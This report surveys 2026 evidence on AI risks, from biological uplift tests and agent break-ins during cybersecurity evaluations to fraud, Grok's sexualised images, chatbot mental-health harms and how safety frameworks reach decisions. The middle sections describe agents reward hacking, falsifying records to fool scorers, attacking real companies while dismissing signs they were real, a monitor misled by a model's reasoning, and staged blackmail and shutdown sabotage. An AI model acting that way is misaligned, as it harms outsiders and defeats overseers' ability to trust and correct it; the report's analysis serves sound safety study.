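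Onava, a protein company, tested 322 designs in the laboratory and detected binding in 35 of them (10.9%), according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had reported 19%. Of the 35 designs that bound, 18 bound to one target and only one bound to another, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

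This is better evidence of capability than a written test because physical molecules behaved as designed. A general-purpose model could do the design work through reasoning and ordinary code. However, the 10.9% measures the whole process and doesn't show how much the specialised models contributed.

The experiment is not evidence that the model can design a weapon. A protein that binds to its target may have no useful or harmful effect in a living body, and oaoage notes that tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later. Professionals did the laboratory work, so the lack of practical skills that held back Hong and colleagues' novices was not an obstacle. The experiment also did not test whether anyone could produce, store or deliver a harmful substance.

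### Whether tests would catch a sudden jump

Hong and colleagues write that policy discussions of this risk have "relied primarily on theoretical projections". People who call the risk speculative can point out that the evidence still comes from test questions, exercises and work with harmless substitutes, and that the largest laboratory trial found no significant effect on its main outcome. If practical skill is the main obstacle, a further ten-point gain on a virology test will change the risk little.

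Mowshowitz accepts that Mythos 5.2 probably isn't dangerous enough to require Anthropic's highest biological safeguards, but doubts that the company's tests would give advance warning of a model that is. He argues that someone will eventually find a way around the models' typical failures, and that people will notice a step change only afterwards. He also asks what score would have changed Anthropic's decision, since the company judges a collection of results rather than using a single cut-off. Anthropic itself described its decision on Mythos 5 in June as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

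Steady progress on the steps of a project could produce a jump in the chance of completing it. Suppose a project has ten steps and all of them must succeed. If each has a 70% chance, the whole project succeeds about 3% of the time. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 90%, 35%. Retries and links between the steps would change these numbers. A model that made each step a little easier might therefore barely affect completion at first and then affect it a great deal. Hong and colleagues found small gains on nearly every step and no gain in completion, which is consistent with either the early part of that curve or a harmless plateau. If one step stays almost impossible without training, the whole project stays almost impossible, however much the others improve. The dispute is largely about whether such a step exists and whether AI can remove it.

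SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no "distinct step change in biological capabilities". This is useful evidence about one model, but it doesn't show that the same tests would detect a jump if one occurred. Anthropic plans to drop one of its older tests, on DNA design, because it doubts that the scores predict whether a design would work biologically.

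Developers are trying to measure skills closer to research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two OpenAI tests. In one, models predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments, so they can't rely on memorised answers. The other measures how much of a simulated laboratory procedure a model can carry out alone. Neither test involves a person working in a laboratory.

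Outside critics also want more experts and independent checks. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace a leading weapons specialist. But it objects that the risk determination may rely on fewer than ten experts, that one automated test may have given the model too little computing time to show its full ability, and that no outside body assessed the biological and chemical risks before release.

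Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be more informative than another written test, but it would be slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and a trial large enough to detect a doubling would need about three times as many people.

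## Evidence that AI agents act outside their instructions

The cyberattacks and weapons plots discussed so far begin with a person who intends harm. An AI agent, which acts through software tools, can also cause harm that nobody asked for. It takes an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, then uses the result to choose the next one, and may repeat this for many hours. Its instructions cover only a few of those steps, so it has to work out the rest, including where to stop.

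An agent that oversteps may be doing one of three things:

- Making an error: it has a fact wrong and would otherwise have behaved properly.
- Pursuing the task recklessly: it has signs that an action is off limits or could hurt someone, but takes it anyway because it helps with the task.
- Deceiving: it produces something designed to mislead a person, or a program that checks its work.

An agent may deceive only to pass a test, without having a hidden aim, which is a goal that a model pursues across many tasks while concealing it. News coverage tends to call all of these behaviours "going rogue", a phrase that Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, criticises as an unhelpful anthropomorphism. The behaviours also need different remedies. Better information can fix an error and different training may reduce recklessness, but a model with a hidden aim might behave well in tests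 because it is being tested.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect their full ability. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the trouble, and GPT-5.6 Sol caused the rest.

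The agents got onto the internet anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, gained administrator-level control of one group of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI explains this as reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. The agents were looking for a way to cheat and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

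The test itself made cheating more likely. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the board.

An outside investigation supports the outline of this account but points to a different motive. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it,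 rather than to steal answers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover.

The agents also tried to deceive the scorer by erasing or falsifying records of their work to hide the cheating. They described these attempts openly in their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers.

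OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the same kind of activity, but they decided the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and resumed cybersecurity testing two days later. It didn't detect the activity behind the break-in until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

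Models built to hack don't account for all of these incidents. In May, an agent assigned to complete a spreadsheet couldn't open some linked files, so it tried to break into an internal service to get them, although nobody had asked it to hack anything.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the results on 30 July. The search had missed some runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident while gathering material for METR.

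Anthropic gave each model a fictional scenario and told it to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The instructions did not limit where the model could look. Anthropic also told the model, incorrectly, that it had no internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open in tests built by Irregular, an outside testing company.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
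|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Explained them away as part of a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and took data | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems after its own target shut down | Decided it was in a copy of the internet, then later recognised a real company and stopped |
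| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after losing access to its target | Assumed they were part of the exercise, though it tried eight times to abort the task |

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On that account, they were mostly errors by models that believed what they had been told. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The new explanation is more credible because it reflects worse on Anthropic's models.

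Researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly judged the evidence to be real at only about 1% of its steps. The researchers then replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the target was real. The model said the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11% without the stronger signs, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before.

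Mythos 5 abandoned that route in every replay only when a message stated outright that it was on the public internet. A model that was merely mistaken should have abandoned it once its assessment changed. This is good evidence that the model was reckless, and also evidence against it having wanted to do harm. However, the replays were artificial, and Anthropic used other models to grade many of the results. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

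The replays also undermined the most reassuring part of the July report, that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own. When researchers replayed the research model from the point where it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of cases. The model stopped much more reliably when it was told that it could end a broken task without penalty, quitting every time within four turns of losing its original target.

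### Rare overall, common in the wrong conditions

The three incidents in Anthropic's first search involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A later search of roughly 481 million records found no further cases as serious. But most of those runs didn't combine an open internet connection with a task the model couldn't finish, so the low rate is weak evidence of how often such incidents occur when both are present.

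Anthropic tried to recreate those conditions in simulations. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, and higher still than in everyday use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also wrote, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. The comparison between models is more informative than the percentages, and it suggests that Mythos 5 was unusually reckless.

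A choice Anthropic made in training may be part of the reason. Anthropic had prepared tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle, but it worried that they made the model lazy. It trained one version with these tasks and one without, and chose the second partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

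### Meta, Google and the British tests

Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company during a cybersecurity test. A spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the model made changes inside the other company's systems (*Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*). Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had promised a full retrospective.

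In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular also ran, according to Willison (2026). Short statements like these establish that the break-ins happened, but not whether a model was mistaken or reckless.

In the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, models from three developers attacked real companies once they could reach them, so the behaviour isn't peculiar to one company's training. The cases aren't independent examples of failed containment, though, because Irregular had a role in all three.

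*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations" in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported its findings on 4 August. Misconfiguration can't explain this behavior, because the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. OpenAI explains that this was done so that agents could find their own tools and work more like a real attacker. Moody describes agents inventing human identities to manipulate people, whereas OpenAI found little sign of deception aimed at humans in the Hugging Face case.

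### Message boards and government websites

Some of OpenAI's agents had also used other people's websites without breaking into them. In the spring, they turned an old German wiki into a message board where they shared help with their tasks. On 26 May, they began posing as one of its administrators, for unknown reasons. OpenAI knew about the episode for weeks without disclosing it, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

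According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI explained that it had classed the wiki episode as misalignment rather than as a security incident like the one involving Hugging Face. The company conceded that it needed to expand its disclosure practices for misalignment. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) then identified more than ten other websites that agents had used in similar ways.

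On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed public information on two US Securities and Exchange Commission websites, as well as census data. It found these visits while reviewing its agents' internet use during training and testing, and it reported no use of the commission's passwords or non-public information. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce said the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. Four days later, the companies that signed the White House accord promised to work to prevent such unintended access.

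The known harm from these visits was slight. But outsiders uncovered much of the activity, and the companies chose when to look for the rest, so there were probably more incidents than those on record.

### How often agents cheat

Incidents can't be used to compare models, because each arose in different conditions. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, launched a public tracker on 1 December that gives models the same tasks. Its cheating test runs each of 25 scenarios repeatedly. Gray Swan counts some reckless behaviour as cheating, as well as attempts to fool a scorer. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

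OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 8.0% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. With only 25 scenarios, the difference between Astra's 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% means little, but chance can't explain the 62-point gap between the lowest and highest rates.

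A low score could still mislead if a model recognises the test or if the graders miss its cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. Efroni's alternative is to plant known shortcuts in the tasks, so that software can detect when an agent takes one.

Gray Swan also argues that cheating on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems where the stakes are higher (Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). The best support is an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight other models never did. The experiment shows that a habit of cheating can spread to break-ins, but because the model was trained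 to cheat, it doesn't show how much risk ordinary levels of cheating add.

Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. This fits OpenAI's view that messages from other agents helped cause the Hugging Face attack.

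None of these figures measures everyday use, where companies add safeguards that the tests leave out. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, 121 of which an AI classifier rated as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many tasks went well, so they can't be used to calculate how often agents misbehave, but they suggest that ordinary users encounter milder overstepping.

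### Staged blackmail and real incidents

Before 2026, the best-known evidence came from invented scenarios. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiment of June 2025, models managed email at a fictional company, where they read that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs of one version of the scenario, and models from several other developers did so at similar rates. Palisade Research found in another 2025 experiment that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. The number fell to 7 when o3 was instructed to allow the shutdown.

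Critics said that these scenarios were contrived. The blackmail scenario presented the model with a threat and a means of blackmail and closed off gentler options, as Anthropic acknowledged. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that work on AI scheming relied too much on anecdotes and lacked proper controls, much like early attempts to teach language to apes.

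The real incidents that followed in 2026 partly answer the objection that staged tests corner the model. The dead ends in these incidents arose by accident, from impossible tasks, missing files and a target machine that switched itself off, and agents then harmed outsiders. It is therefore no longer reasonable to dismiss a staged test simply because it leaves the model no good way to finish.

But the incidents don't confirm what the 2025 experiments seemed to show. In the companies' accounts, the agents were trying to complete assigned tasks, and no model blackmailed anyone to avoid being replaced. Most of the agents that broke into companies had been told to attack something, even if the target was fictional.

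### Whether the models have hidden aims

AI agents' recklessness on real systems is well documented, as is their use of deception to complete tasks. The claim that agents have stable hidden goals is much stronger. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases, and reward hacking accounts for most of what OpenAI's agents did.

METR's report describes the behaviour that is hardest to explain if agents care only about their own scores. Some agents joined experiments that risked making them fail their own tasks in order to gather information for the others. This could be a sign of a shared goal, but OpenAI offers the simpler explanation that it had trained its models to work in teams and the habit carried over. To establish that a model has a hidden aim, researchers would need to find it pursuing the same goal across unrelated tasks where doing so earned no reward, and concealing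 that goal. None of the disclosed cases meets that standard.

Investigators' failure to find such an aim is only weak evidence that none exists, because they depend heavily on what models write about their own reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The rate was low because the monitor relied on the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the record of its actions, the monitor flagged about half of them.

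## Evidence on fraud, fake images and harm to users

Fraud, fake sexual images and harm to users' mental health already affect ordinary people through widely used AI products. These harms do not depend on autonomous agents or future advances in capability. Strong evidence shows that they occur, but it is harder to establish how much AI adds to them, because fraud, sexual abuse and mental illness were common before chatbots.

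### Fraud and impersonation

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which publishes yearly totals of the crimes victims report to it, first counted AI-related crime separately in its report on 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that victims reported losing to all internet crime. Scammers used AI to make fake profiles, cloned voices, identity documents, and videos of public figures or the victim's relatives.

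Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is 71% of the AI total but only 7% of the $8.6 billion people lost to investment scams overall.

The FBI's figures cover only complaints that mentioned AI, as PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* explains, and victims can mention AI only if they recognise or suspect it. Someone fooled by a cloned voice may report a call from a relative, and an email written by a chatbot looks like any other. Better fakes could therefore make the count less complete. Many victims also never report the fraud. The FBI acknowledges that its AI figures could be too low.

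Other errors inflate the count. A victim may blame AI for an ordinary edited photo, or mention it because the scam involved shares in a fake AI company. Even a perfect count wouldn't show how much money AI helped criminals steal, since some victims would have been deceived without it. Scammers impersonating government officials, for instance, cost victims $797.9 million in 2025 across all methods, according to the FBI's IC3.

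One year of data is too little to show a trend, and the FBI probably won't publish comparable figures for 2026 until spring 2027. The main official evidence from 2026 concerns advertising. On 3 December, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that Facebook and Instagram had displayed millions of scam advertisements billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-made content to impersonate public figures who had supposedly profited from an investment. The Commission did not say how many of the advertisements did this, and the number of displays does not show how many people were defrauded. Meta can still contest the finding.

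### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, a sister company of the social network X. Users of X can address Grok in a public thread, and it replies there with text or an image. Producing a fake nude used to require finding a special tool, uploading a photo and posting the result somewhere else. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that Grok combined these steps into a single public request.

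In late December 2025, xAI added a button for editing any image on X, including other people's photos. Users began asking Grok to undress women and children. On 31 December, Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

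Conger and colleagues, who work for The New York Times, used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated a total of just over three million, including men and children. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined a separate set of more than 20,000. The percentages differ partly because each group counted something different:

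| Source | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluid | 65% of images |
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
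| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | A request to sexualise a real person without consent, which Grok carried out | About 3% of conversations that produced an image |

None of the three January definitions depends on consent, so those totals probably include some images of invented people or of users who asked for pictures of themselves. The Center estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children by scaling up from the 101 it found in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age or content could widen it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which overstates both the certainty of the estimate and what the Center measured. But the 101 images are enough to show that Grok's safeguards failed repeatedly.

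Fontana and colleagues assessed consent most carefully because they examined each request alongside its result. An AI model flagged 2,643 of about 50,000 conversations, but the estimate fell to about 1,500 once the researchers added human annotation. Automatic classifiers may therefore have inflated the January figures too. About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women, and nearly a quarter were private individuals rather than public figures.

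X had restricted Grok before that study began. On 8 January it limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying users, and it later barred the account from showing real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of images with people in minimal clothing fell to about 10% by mid-January. The restrictions helped, but Fontana and colleagues found non-consensual images throughout their five weeks of data. Reuters also found that Grok still sexualised people after users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

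Fake sexual images were a problem before Grok, and much of the trade remains on small websites. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 such sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that about one in six women members were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. "Associated with" covers pages that link a politician's biography to an undressing tool, and leftover search results. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight members, all women, or about 3% of the women in the parliament.

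### What regulators found

Canada's privacy regulator published the most detailed findings in June 2026. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) concluded that both companies had broken the country's privacy law by using people's images without valid consent. Before the episode, xAI had assessed the privacy risks of Grok in general but not those of its public account on X, reasoning that the account only gave users another way to reach existing features. It had also rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk.

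The companies disagreed with the findings, arguing that users are mainly responsible for what they generate and that the companies were taking all reasonable steps to stop abuse. X said its changes had cut violations by about half, but the Commissioner couldn't tell what number had been halved. The companies refused to suspend the image tool until they had proved that their safeguards worked, though they agreed to annual outside audits. The Commissioner considered the matter unresolved and has asked for the power to issue fines and binding orders.

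Accounts also conflict over how far the January restrictions went. xAI told the Commissioner that it had extended them to Grok's separate app and website on 14 January. Eight days later, Conger and colleagues reported that both still let users generate sexual content in private.

Britain and the EU can fine X but had not decided their Grok cases by early December. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January and narrowed it to illegal content in October. By then it had not issued a provisional finding. The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, as EU law requires. Vergnolle notes that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI undressing tools took effect the week her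 article was published.

### A small percentage of 800 million people

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these shares of the people active in a given week:

- 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent.
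- 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Of 800 million users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning, and 0.07% is 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give a correct yearly total, because many people probably appear in more than one week.

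The numbers are also sensitive to small errors. OpenAI compares its detection system to a medical test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 800,000 users were planning suicide and the system found 80% of them, it would correctly flag 640,000 people. Wrongly flagging 0.07% of everyone else would add about 560,000, bringing the total to about 1.2 million, which matches the published share. Nearly half of those flagged would be false alarms, and the system would have missed 160,000 people who were planning suicide.

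Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Any group of 800 million people includes many in crisis, and some may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to know how the same people, or very similar ones, fare without it.

ChatGPT's replies matter whatever caused the users' distress. If it gave dangerous answers to 1% of those 1.2 million people, that would be 12,000 people a week. OpenAI estimated that an update had made replies 65% less likely to break its guidelines on suicide and self-harm. In hard conversations, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. These results are good evidence that the replies improved by OpenAI's standards, but they don't measure what happened to the users afterwards.

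### Studies of people who use chatbots

Experiments have found short-term benefits from AI companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews work in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment it covers, texting a companion daily helped less than texting a randomly assigned human peer, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

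Longer use gives more reason for concern. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed people who used a chatbot for four weeks. By the end, they were slightly less lonely, but they socialised slightly less with real people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The study randomly assigned them to different kinds of chatbot use but had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain the changes in loneliness and socialising, as the researchers acknowledge.

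*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63% who dropped out, but no correction can fully recover the missing answers. People may also have turned to the chatbot because their lives were getting worse.

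These results are compatible, since a chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening and still displace friendships over a year. But they provide very little evidence about suicide or psychosis. At OpenAI's rates, a group of 439 people would contain, on average, less than one person showing signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Studies of the most serious harms would need far more participants, or health records linked to chatbot use.

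### The lawsuits

Lawsuits can describe individual cases in detail that surveys can't. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in an American court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter to take her own life (*Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, The Straits Times, 2026). A man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot worsened his delusions (*Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, Law360).

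In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

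These are allegations rather than court findings, and the number of suits doesn't measure how common the harm is. The suits' most useful evidence may be the chat logs, which can show what ChatGPT wrote and whether its safeguards worked but not, on their own, what the person would have done without it.

### Why safety frameworks say little about these harms

The companies' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, partly because of how they define the harms they cover. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Internet crimes reported to the FBI in 2025 caused losses of about $21 billion, which would fall far short of that scale even if AI had played a part in every crime.

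OpenAI's framework also looks for risks that are new and either sudden or impossible to remedy. A bank can sometimes recover stolen money, and a company can change a chatbot's behaviour within days, but nobody can undo an epidemic. Developers can reasonably want a special process for dangers that leave no chance to learn from mistakes.

Capability thresholds also poorly suit everyday harms. Cloning a voice or making a fake nude from a photo doesn't require a frontier model, so a threshold for either would have been crossed long ago. The damage in the Grok case depended heavily on the product's design, which put an edit button beside other people's photos and made replies visible to everyone, so a test of the model alone could have missed the risk.

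Companies handle such harms through usage rules, content filters and other tests instead. OpenAI's standard pre-release tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 the company added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies. The 2023 White House commitments included work on watermarks to identify AI-made content. The Future of Life Institute grades companies separately on "current harms".

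Critics can still object that the separate processes are weaker than the frameworks. A framework commits a company in advance to act when a model reaches a certain level, but OpenAI announced its new mental health tests without naming a score that would stop a release. The risk assessments that regulators examined were weaker still. xAI rated sexualised deepfakes a low risk before Grok produced them in huge numbers, and the European Commission found that Meta had left the risk of scam advertisements largely unchanged through four annual reports.

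The definition of severity is also open to challenge, because it suits a single catastrophe better than many separate injuries that are each too small to meet it. The companies' reasons justify treating these harms separately, but not less strictly. A rule for everyday harms could take effect when measured abuse reaches a set rate, rather than when a model reaches a set capability, and require the company to withdraw a feature until the rate falls. The Canadian Commissioner asked for something similar when he recommended suspending Grok's image tool, and X and xAI refused.

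## How a safety framework turns test results into decisions

A safety framework sets out a sequence of steps for handling the severe risks it covers. The company names a danger, decides what level of capability would be too dangerous, tests its model, compares the results with that level, adds safeguards, decides whether to release the model, and publishes an account of what it did. Outsiders have a small role in most of these steps, so a framework's effect depends heavily on how the company uses its discretion.

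### The steps and who decides

A company first names a severe risk and works out how a model could contribute to it. Developers call this account a threat model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compiles extracts from the companies' policies. The process doesn't cover dangers that nobody has named. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, measurable dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It has none for hacking, although Anthropic tests its models for that ability and adds safeguards against misuse.

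The company then sets a capability threshold, usually in words rather than as a test score. Anthropic's lower biology threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's equivalent is "meaningful" help to novices beyond what the tools of 2021 could give them. The fixed date means that small increases across releases add up. If a company compared each new model only with the one before it, ten releases that each gave 10% more help would all look like small steps, yet together they would multiply the help by about 2.6. Neither company's wording gives a number for how much help is too much.

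The next step is testing, for which company staff normally choose the tasks, the tools the model may use and how long it may work on them. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering its released models and some internal ones. It must also analyse the risks of any new model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

Someone then has to decide whether the results mean the model has crossed the threshold. METR found that xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds programming models, relied heavily on benchmark scores, but most companies weigh many kinds of results together. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will be decisive.

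A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger safeguards. At the lower biology threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate AI programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. It also vets users who need an exemption, pays outsiders to report jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) and protects the model weights from theft. Few frameworks specify how well such measures must work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards are good enough.

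Crossing a threshold therefore doesn't normally stop a release. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), the company's own teams rated the model "high risk" before safeguards, though not for loss of control. After Meta added several layers of protection and tested them, its teams concluded that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower" in every area, and Meta released the model.

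At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. After approving a Risk Report, they share it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board. The board and the trust have to give their approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rival models already pose much of the same danger.

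Finally, the company decides what to leave out and publishes the rest of its reasoning. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction and to show the full report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version hides too much. It must obtain a full outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the redactions would keep readers from judging the conclusions. The trust can also request a review. Anthropic has sought more outside scrutiny than these rules require, and METR has reviewed parts of several of its reports.

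### From one policy to twelve

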